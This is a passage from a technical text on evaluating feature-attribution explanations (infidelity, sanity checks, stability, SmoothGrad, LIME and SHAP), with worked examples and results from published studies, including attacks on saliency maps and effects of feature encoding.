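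They therefore measured how closely each method satisfies it. For each input and group size, they drew 100 random groups of features and correlated the sum of each group's attributions with the actual change in output. Removing one feature at a time did best for small groups but got worse as the groups grew, and Integrated Gradients did better for large groups. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods had almost perfect correlations at nearly every group size, because each word contributed to the output almost independently of the others.

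### Infidelity

A correlation doesn't reveal whether attributions have the right size, since doubling all of them leaves it unchanged. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, used the average squared error instead, and called it infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random perturbation that specifies how much to subtract from each feature. The term $I\cdot\phi$ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and $f(x)-f(x-I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity tests explanations under substantial changes to the input. Yeh and colleagues proposed max-sensitivity for slight changes, which should leave the explanation much the same.

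Suppose a tester of the bank's model removes income, repayment history or both, each with probability 1/3. The score falls from 1 to 0 every time. An attribution $(a,b)$ predicts a fall of $a$, $b$ or $a+b$, so its infidelity is

$$\tfrac13\big[(a-1)^2+(b-1)^2+(a+b-1)^2\big]$$

| Attribution | Squared error, income removed | Squared error, repayment history removed | Squared error, both removed | Infidelity |
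|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values (0.5, 0.5) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Lowest possible (2/3, 2/3) | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The winner, (2/3, 2/3), is neither the gradient nor the Shapley values, and it wins only for this mixture of perturbations. If the tester removes both features with probability $p$ and otherwise removes one of them at random, the best attribution gives each feature

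$$\frac{1+p}{1+3p}$$

This is 1 when the tester removes only single features, and it approaches 0.5 when the tester almost always removes both. So the choice of perturbations strongly affects which explanation scores best.

Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods each minimize infidelity for some choice of perturbation. For every row below except the gradient, the usual form of the attribution is the optimal $\phi$ multiplied by the change in each feature.

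| Perturbation | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Change one feature by a tiny amount | Gradient |
| Set one feature at a time to zero | Removing one feature at a time |
| Move all features to the baseline together | Any attribution with completeness, such as Integrated Gradients |
| Set random groups of features to zero, with the weights of Kernel SHAP | Shapley values |

Anyone claiming that one method is more faithful than another therefore needs to specify the perturbations used to compare them. For instance, Yeh and colleagues designed a new explanation to minimise infidelity when random squares of an image are removed, then measured infidelity the same way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Because their explanation was optimised for the perturbation used in the test, it was almost certain to score best. It scored 0.46, against 1.20 for SHAP, 1.88 for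 Integrated Gradients and 2.38 for the gradient multiplied by the input.

They also checked whether low infidelity helps people. They made pictures with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two classifiers on them. One relied on the photograph. The other learned to rely on the caption because they replaced 60% of the photographs with random ones during its training. Sixteen people saw explanations of both classifiers and had to say which half each classifier was using.

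| Explanation | Infidelity | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Lowest-infidelity explanation | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Guessing would give 0.50, so the three standard methods were useless for this task. The order of the four agrees with their infidelity, but each share rests on only 32 answers, and the standard methods are one correct answer apart. The fourth explanation's success is also less impressive because Yeh and colleagues computed it for perturbations that remove either the left or the right half of the picture, which is the split the participants had to judge. The experiment shows that people can read an explanation built around the question they must answer, but not whether low infidelity helps when nobody knows beforehand which parts of the input to compare.

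### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test uses only the ranking of the features. The tester removes them one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. In an insertion test, the tester starts from the baseline and puts the features back in the same order, and the output should rise quickly. The usual score for either test is the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

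The deletion test picks out features that the output needs, while the insertion test picks out features that are enough to produce it. In the bank's model at (1, 1), deleting either feature takes the score from 1 to 0, so every ranking does as well as possible on deletion. Inserting either feature first leaves the score at 0, so every ranking looks poor on insertion. For a model that returns the larger of the two features, every ranking looks poor on deletion and does as well as possible on insertion.

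Which ranking of features has the larger effect can also depend on how many features are deleted. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in the order given by each ranking. The ranking made by removing one pixel at a time changed the model's output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Removing a single pixel from a large patch may hardly change the output, even when the patch as a whole matters.

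Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to such tests. An image with scattered pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange and not because the pixels were important. Testers can reduce the problem by replacing patches with blurred copies instead of black squares, though the scores then depend on the replacement chosen.

### Randomising the model

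A tester can also change the model instead of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from the observation that some saliency maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp changes of brightness in a picture. An edge detector doesn't use a model, so its outlines can't explain one, however sensible they look.

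One test compares the explanation for a trained network with the explanation for the same network after its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are replaced with random ones. In the cascading version, the tester randomises the layer nearest the output, then the next layer down as well, and so on to the input. In the independent version, the tester randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. If the explanation barely changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned, so a developer can't use it to find out what went wrong in training.

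Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. The plain gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse heat map. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. It computes the gradient but discards negative signals on the way back through the network, which makes the maps crisp. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, also failed.

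In a companion test, a network was trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing about digits and can only guess on new images. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test depends on whether the tester keeps the signs of the attributions. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues had reported that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly showed in a reply, *A Note about* (2018), that Integrated Gradients passes if the signs are kept. *Sanity Checks* reports both versions. With absolute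 values, the maps before and after randomisation rank the pixels similarly, and a viewer can still make out the bird in the picture. With signs, the rank correlation drops to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomised.

A linear model shows why an attribution map can keep its shape when the model's weights are randomised. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives pixel $i$ the attribution $w_ix_i$, where $w_i$ is its weight. In an image of four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1), the two black pixels get zero whatever the weights are, and the two white pixels get their own weights. If we ignore signs, the white pixels always rank above the black ones, and the rank correlation between any two sets of weights is either 0.78 or 1. If we keep the signs, the correlation averages zero over random weights, because flipping the sign of every random weight reverses the ranking. The shape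 that survives randomisation comes from the image, while the information about the model is largely in the signs, which a developer discards by displaying only absolute values.

Yeh and colleagues found the same split when they randomised only the final layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier. The figures are rank correlations between the explanations before and after randomisation, so lower is better.

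| Explanation | With signs | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Lowest infidelity for random squares | 0.13 | 0.28 |

### Does failing the test condemn a method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that Guided Backpropagation may have failed the sanity check because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method responds to the model.

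Yona and Greenfeld built tasks that require a network to ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object that belonged to a fixed list of five classes, which included espresso. Maps from a random network covered both photographs. After training, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. Results on altered digits were similar. Yona and Greenfeld did not score these maps, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also concludes that a failure concerns a combination of method, network and task. This helps little when a developer works with ordinary photographs, because the trained and random maps still look the same there.

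Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test ranks methods in almost the opposite order to deletion. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies. The network's score fell considerably faster when the patches were ranked by Guided Backpropagation than by the gradient or Integrated Gradients. The same was true of several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet results agree, with an infidelity of 0.15 for Guided Backpropagation and about 0.25 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

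Part of the reason is that noise does well on the randomisation test. Testers often compare the two maps, $A$ and $B$, with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images are. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A program that ignored the network and printed random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

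A network with random upper layers also still behaves somewhat like the original. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful explanation should leave the lake blank both before and after the randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay influential too. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of units is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more to a positive signal in a random unit above them. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When they randomised a single layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

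This makes results for single layers hard to interpret. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that explains why a network places two images close together or far apart. Randomising layers from the top down gave correlations between −0.24 and 0.28, which is a clear pass, but randomising only the fourth layer gave 0.92. Either the explanation missed a real change or that layer made little difference to the network, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

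Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass. This seems right. Even a pass proves little because, as *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) points out, an explanation that changes with the model can still describe it incorrectly.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two new versions, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) takes them further. The smooth version averages explanations over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that noise in a single map counts for less. The efficient version drops the comparison of maps. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

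$$\frac{\xi(E_{\text{random}})-\xi(E_{\text{trained}})}{\xi(E_{\text{trained}})}$$

Here $E$ is the explanation and $\xi$ is its complexity, usually the entropy of the attributions. Entropy is low when a few features get most of the credit. Suppose the explanation for the trained network gives 90% of the credit to one of two regions, and the explanation for the random network splits the credit equally. The entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit, an increase of 113%. *REPEAT* (2024), which applies the measure to estimates of uncertainty, treats a high positive value as good and a negative one as bad.

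The efficient version correctly gives the program that prints random dots a score of about zero, because its output is equally complex before and after randomisation. But it assumes that a trained network relies on fewer features than a random one. The Shapley values for the bank's applicant, (0.5, 0.5), already have the highest possible entropy for two features, so randomisation can't raise it. The score therefore can't be positive, even though the values fairly describe a model that uses both features equally.

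*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite image classifiers, pairs the efficient version with a test that leaves the network unchanged. The tester compares an explanation for the correct class with one for a different class, and the two should differ. This avoids Binder and colleagues' objection that nobody would use a half-random network. The test still measures the difference with SSIM, so random dots would again score very well.

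## When should an explanation stay the same, and does it?

An applicant who is still refused after correcting her income by 10 dollars would expect the reasons to stay much the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that a useful explanation has to hold for inputs close to the one being explained, not only for that exact input. They show how easily this fails with a photograph of a bull mastiff, which an image classifier recognised with a probability of 0.7308. When they altered the photograph so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference, the classifier gave the same answer with a probability of 0.7307, but the two saliency maps looked remarkably different.

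### Measures of stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure instability with a local Lipschitz ratio:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\frac{\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|}{\|y-x\|}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, and $r$ is the radius within which $y$ counts as a neighbour. Dividing by the distance gives the change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. The usual Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs, but this measure covers only neighbours because we don't expect two very different applicants to get similar explanations. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare only real people in the test set who are within $r$ of each other.

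The ratio can be infinite, which makes it hard to estimate. The max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues leaves out the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(x)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

This is finite whenever the attributions are bounded, and a tester can estimate it from randomly chosen neighbours. The estimate is usually too low, because the sample is unlikely to include the worst neighbour when the input has hundreds of pixels.

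Both measures treat two inputs as equivalent because they are close together, but the model may process them differently. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, give an example with a small neural network. Some neighbours of a point get the same predicted class, although their activations inside the network resemble those of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose relative stability:

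$$\max_{y}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(y)-\phi(x)}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\Delta(x,y),\,\varepsilon\big)}$$

The maximum covers neighbours with the same predicted class, and the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The numerator is the proportional change in each attribution, which allows comparisons between methods that produce numbers of very different sizes. The denominator $\Delta$ has three versions:

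- Relative input stability divides by the proportional change in the input.
- Relative representation stability divides by the proportional change in the activations of an inner layer, so an explanation may change more where the model's internal processing changes more.
- Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's raw output scores, called logits, and is meant for models whose internals the tester can't see.

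Despite the names, a high value means an unstable explanation. Because the numerator measures proportional change, an attribution close to zero can change by a huge percentage and dominate the result even though the feature hardly matters.

Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz ratio can differ greatly for the ReLU function, $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, a standard building block of neural networks. Its gradient is 1 above zero and 0 below. At $x=0.01$ with a radius of 0.1, some neighbours are below zero, so the max-sensitivity of the gradient is 1. The nearest of these neighbours is just over 0.01 away, so the Lipschitz ratio is $1/0.01=100$. At $x=0.001$ the ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero, while the max-sensitivity stays at 1.

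Now average the gradient uniformly over ±0.1 around each input, which is a simple form of SmoothGrad. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the result is

$$\bar\phi(x)=\frac{x+0.1}{0.2}$$

This is 0.55 at $x=0.01$ and 0.05 at $x=-0.09$, the far end of the neighbourhood. The max-sensitivity is therefore 0.5. The table assumes that the predicted class is the same throughout and that $\varepsilon$ is very small.

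| Measure at $x=0.01$ | Gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 100 | 5 |
| Relative input stability | 1 | 0.09 |
| Relative output stability | 100 | 91 |

Averaging makes the Lipschitz ratio 20 times smaller but barely improves relative output stability. For inputs below zero, the model's output is always 0 but the averaged gradient keeps falling, so the explanation still changes.

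### Is a stable explanation a good one?

A constant explanation, such as "income" for every applicant, gets a perfect score of 0 on all of these measures. Real methods can combine high stability with low accuracy, or the reverse. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on white-box models, which supplied reference explanations. LIME was the least stable but came closest to the reference.

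Some researchers define "stability" so that a constant explanation doesn't automatically have it. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is a set of selected features, and it is stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the prediction. The bank's model $f=x_1x_2$ approves the applicant at (1, 1). An explanation that selects only income is unstable, because the model refuses her given income alone but approves her once repayment history is added. But this definition can also be satisfied trivially, by selecting every feature.

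The other objection is that if a model is unstable, its explanations may need to be unstable too. A gradient explanation of $\max(0,x)$ jumps at zero because the function's slope jumps there. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the explanation's purpose. They give the example of an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, in a way that varies from image to image. A developer debugging the classifier needs to see the noise in the explanation. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the photographs may prefer an explanation that leaves it out. That explanation may be more stable than the model, but it hides something the model uses.

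There is a limit to how much instability the model can excuse. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much less stable than the model's output, it must have high infidelity somewhere nearby. Let $A$ be the largest change in the drop that the attribution predicts for a perturbation $I$ as the input moves within the radius. Let $B$ and $B'$ be the largest changes in the model's output around $x$ and around the perturbed input $x-I$. If $A$ is larger than $B+B'$, then at some point within the radius

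$$\text{infidelity}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{A-B-B'}{2}\right)^2$$

Suppose we test $\max(0,x)$ by subtracting 1 from inputs near 0.01. The gradient predicts a drop of 1 for inputs above zero and no drop for inputs below, so $A=1$. The output changes by at most 0.1 around $x$ and not at all around $x-1$, so the infidelity must reach at least $0.45^2\approx0.20$ somewhere. For the averaged gradient, $A$ is 0.5 and this lower bound falls to 0.04. The gradient describes the slope correctly but predicts the effect of a large change poorly.

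### Can smoothing improve both stability and faithfulness?

Yeh and colleagues study smoothed explanations, which average the explanations of neighbouring inputs $z$ with weights $k(x,z)$ that add up to 1:

$$\phi_k(x)=\int \phi(z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

Their theorem on stability states that

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\phi_k,x)\ \le\ \int \mathrm{SENS}(\phi,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

so the smoothed explanation is at most as sensitive as the original explanation is on average around $x$. The proof requires the weights to depend only on the position of $z$ relative to $x$. For $\max(0,x)$ at 0.01, the theorem guarantees a max-sensitivity of at most 0.95, and the actual value is 0.5.

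Because the comparison is with an average, smoothing can make an explanation less stable at a particular input. At $x=0.15$, every neighbour within 0.1 has a gradient of 1, so the plain gradient has a max-sensitivity of 0. Smoothing spreads the jump at zero over a wider range, so the averaged gradient falls from 1 at 0.15 to 0.75 at 0.05, and its max-sensitivity is 0.25.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) bounds the Lipschitz ratio instead. For SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the ratio never exceeds $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the model's largest gradient and $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation. For $\max(0,x)$ with $\sigma=0.1$, the bound is 5 and the SmoothGrad explanation's steepest slope is about 4. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so it is as strong for an image as for a loan application.

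For faithfulness, Yeh and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k,x)\ \le\ \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \mathrm{INFD}(\phi,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

To define the constants, let $\delta(z)=f(z)-f(z-I)$ be the actual drop in output at $z$, and let $e(z)=I\cdot\phi(z)-\delta(x)$ be the error from using a neighbour's explanation at $x$. Then

$$C_1=\max_x\frac{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(\delta(z)-\delta(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[e(z)^2\big]},\qquad C_2=\max_x\frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(\mathbb{E}_z\,e(z))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[e(z)^2\big]}$$

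$C_1$ is small if the model responds similarly to the perturbations at $x$ and at its neighbours, and the explanations have large errors. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if the neighbours' errors cancel each other out. The paper states the condition as $C_1\le1/\sqrt2$, but that is too weak, because $1-2\sqrt{C_1}$ is positive only when $C_1$ is below 1/4. If $C_1$ is 0.04, smoothing is certain to bring infidelity below the neighbourhood average only when $C_2$ is below 0.6.

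Smoothing helps when the explanation is noisier than the model. In the $\max(0,x)$ example at $x=0.01$, if the tester's perturbations are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, averaging the gradient over ±0.1 cuts the infidelity from 0.0012 to 0.0006. But smoothing too widely makes the explanation less accurate. At $x=0.5$, the gradient of 1 predicts the effect of these perturbations perfectly, and averaging over ±2 lowers it to 0.625.

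To test this on real networks, Yeh and colleagues took 50 images from each of MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They used a radius of 0.1 and smoothed over ±0.2. They scaled every explanation to a length of 1 before measuring its sensitivity. Two explanations of length 1 that are at right angles, and so have nothing in common, are about 1.41 apart.

| Images and form of attribution | Explanation | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
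|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raw | Gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, raw | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| MNIST, raw | Guided Backpropagation | 0.85 | 0.23 | 4.13 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, multiplied by input | Gradient | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| MNIST, multiplied by input | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| MNIST, multiplied by input | Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.29 | 2.38 | 1.88 |
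| CIFAR-10, multiplied by input | Gradient | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, multiplied by input | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| CIFAR-10, multiplied by input | Guided Backpropagation | 1.18 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.93 |
| ImageNet, multiplied by input | Gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, multiplied by input | Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
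| ImageNet, multiplied by input | Guided Backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Smoothing improved the scores in 22 of 24 comparisons, although Yeh and colleagues write that it improved both max-sensitivity and infidelity for every explanation and data set. The two exceptions were the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10, which stayed at 1.15, and Guided Backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet, which stayed at 0.15. Infidelity fell by only 0.01 for the other ImageNet explanations, and the smoothed explanations on CIFAR-10 were still very unstable. The large gains in both measures were on handwritten digits.

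An explanation with low infidelity can also have high sensitivity. The explanation that Yeh and colleagues optimised for low infidelity had an infidelity of 0.04 on ImageNet, far lower than any other, but its max-sensitivity of 1.33 was the highest.

As the smoothing width on MNIST increased from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose. A developer who chose the width by stability alone would therefore always choose the widest. Developers should instead choose the width that minimizes infidelity, measured with perturbations that fit the question the explanation is meant to answer.

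### LIME and SHAP

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design, because its random samples differ from run to run. This variation inflates the Lipschitz ratio. If two explanations of the same applicant typically differ by 0.05 between runs, two applicants who are 0.001 apart will have a ratio of about 50, even if the model treats them identically. A tester should therefore measure the variation between runs before changing the input.

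Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, did this by running each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four data sets, which cover diabetes, heart disease, customer churn and mobile phones. The 50 runs give a spread of values for every feature. Conti and colleagues then measure how far the spreads $p$ and $q$ of two features are apart:

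$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The distance is 0 if the spreads coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose income has an average attribution of 0.30 and debt 0.26, and both vary between runs in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The distance is then 0.81. If debt's average were 0.22 instead, the distance would be 0.98, and the bank could be much more confident that income ranks above debt. The tester sets a minimum distance, and the method's $k$-stability is the number of top features separated by at least that much.

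For random forests, which combine many decision trees, SHAP was more stable than LIME. Its $k$-stability was at least as high as LIME's in every churn and diabetes case, in 96% of the mobile phone cases and in 74% of the heart disease cases. On churn and diabetes, SHAP had enough samples for its attributions to be nearly identical in every run. A developer can therefore make attributions more stable between runs by using more samples, which takes more computing time. Stability between runs doesn't guarantee that neighbouring inputs get similar attributions. The plain gradient never varies between runs, but it still jumps from 0 to 1 in the $\max(0,x)$ example.

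Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether neighbouring inputs get similar explanations. On a data set with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but when the model was a neural network, their explanations for some neighbours were very different. They also compared seven methods on a network that classified MNIST digits. When they added random noise to a digit, the predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically. LIME attributes the prediction to a few whole patches of the image, so a small change can add a large area to the explanation or remove one.

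They concluded that methods that query a model with altered inputs, including LIME and SHAP, are less stable than gradient methods. Their search for the worst neighbour used up to 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. A shorter search tends to find milder cases, so this difference favoured LIME and SHAP. However, part of LIME's instability may be variation between runs, which this test doesn't separate out.

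Agarwal and colleagues compared six explanation methods and a control that assigned importance at random, using data on German bank customers, defendants in American courts and people's incomes. They made 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 test cases per data set. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best, by 12.7% on average, when they divided the change in the explanation by the change in the model's activations or output.

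The ranking also depends on the measure. In the 2021 white-box comparison, SHAP had the lowest Lipschitz ratios, but the third method, LPI, did better on two measures based on each case's top five features. The most consistent finding is that LIME is less stable than SHAP. However, LIME was more accurate in the 2021 comparison, so its lower stability doesn't necessarily mean people should prefer SHAP.

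### Saliency maps and deliberate changes

Random noise shows how much an explanation might change under ordinary measurement error. An attacker can instead search for the worst change. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) presents a program that changes an image to alter its explanation as much as possible, while changing no pixel by more than a small amount and keeping the predicted class the same.

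They tried attacks with three different goals: reducing the importance of the top-ranked pixels, shifting the centre of the saliency map as far as possible, and concentrating the importance in a region the attacker chose. They applied the attacks to 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and to CIFAR-10. The explanations came from the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. They compared the pixel rankings before and after each attack and counted how many of the top pixels remained at the top. In all cases, the attack could produce dramatically different maps without changing the predicted class. Such a map could mislead a doctor who used it to choose a biopsy site.

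The reason is the same jump in slope as in $\max(0,x)$. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a great many regions and is linear within each, so its gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the border. With so many regions, almost any image is close to a border, and a small step across it can change the gradient's direction. This also makes the attack harder to compute, because a gradient that is constant within a region doesn't show which way to change the image. Ghorbani and colleagues solved this by computing the attack on a smoothed version of the network and then using the altered image on the original network.

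The attack keeps the predicted class fixed but not its probability, so some of the change in a map may reflect a real change in how the model processes the image. That is less likely to account for the change in the bull mastiff's map, since its probability moved by only 0.0001.

### The same data in a different encoding

Developers can store a black pixel as 0 and a white one as 1, or as −1 and 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this choice to change the input without changing the model's behaviour at all. They trained a network on MNIST digits stored from 0 to 1. Then they made a second network for digits stored from −1 to 0, by adjusting only the constants that the first layer adds to its sums:

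$$b_2=b_1-w\cdot m$$

Here $w$ is the weight vector of a unit in that layer, $m$ is the shift in the pixel values, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the unit's constants before and after the adjustment. The adjustment cancels the shift, so both networks give identical outputs for every digit.

The gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, but the gradient multiplied by the input produced different ones. In the original encoding, the black background is 0 and gets no attribution, while the white digit's attribution equals the gradient. In the shifted encoding, the digit is 0 and gets no attribution, while the background's attribution is minus the gradient. Kindermans and colleagues used the same weakness to plant a picture in an explanation, building a shift from a drawing of a cat to produce the attribution they wanted. SmoothGrad didn't help, because averaging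 a method's maps preserves the method's flaws.

Integrated Gradients attributions changed when the baseline was an image of zeros but not when it was a black image. Zero means white in the shifted encoding, so the zero baseline compares the digit with a white image. Kindermans and colleagues then used a checkerboard as the shift, and the black baseline failed too, because no image with a single pixel value is the right reference any more. Applying the shift to the baseline as well keeps the attributions the same for any shift, since the difference $x-x'$ and the outputs along the path don't change. The failures therefore come from not updating the baseline when the shift changes its meaning. Sarpong and Commey trace many such failures to unreported choices and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

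Encoding also affects explanations for tables of personal data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer groups ages into ranges. For example, suppose four applicants are aged 30, 40, 50 and 40, and a linear model adds one point for each year of age. Their average age is 40, so the 30-year-old gets a marginal SHAP value of −10 for age. If the developer replaces every age under 50 with the median of that group, which is 40, the average rises to 42.5. Her attribution then shrinks to −2.5, so age looks a quarter as important even though the model hasn't changed.

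Hwang and colleagues found the same effect in a model's prediction that a person in American census data had a low income. With exact ages, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. They then sorted ages into 12 equal ranges and used the median of each, without changing the model or the SHAP program. The weight fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place.

They also retrained the model for each way of grouping ages, and the rank of age shifted by up to 20 places for some people. Part of this larger shift comes from the model itself, because a model trained on coarse ages has less information about age. The figure therefore shows how much a developer's choices affect the final explanation, but it doesn't measure SHAP's instability.

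Someone who wants to hide the role of age can search for the age ranges that hide it best, without changing the model. Hwang and colleagues required the attributions to add up to the model's original decision for at least as many people as with equal ranges. Even with just two age ranges, the attributions matched the decision for 89% of people in the income data. But this is a weak check, because it doesn't test how the credit is divided between features. Grouping also replaces the applicant's real age with a different one, so the explanation describes the model's response to the altered record. An auditor who receives only the processed data can't notice this. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also cover how developers prepared the data.

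### Separating the method's instability from the model's

The stability of an explanation depends heavily on the model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves, for SHAP and two other methods, that the more likely a model is to be smooth around a typical input, the more likely similar inputs are to get similar explanations. Yeh and colleagues compared gradient explanations of an ordinary MNIST network with those of a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Max-sensitivity was 91% lower on the resistant network, and infidelity was 85% lower.

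A comparison of methods on one model may therefore not carry over to another. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, propose a measure that is meant to assess the method independently of the model. They argue that two inputs are similar only if the model gives them similar scores. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average change in the explanation over such inputs:

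$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\big],\qquad |F(x)-F(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\quad \|x-\tilde x\|_2\le\rho$$

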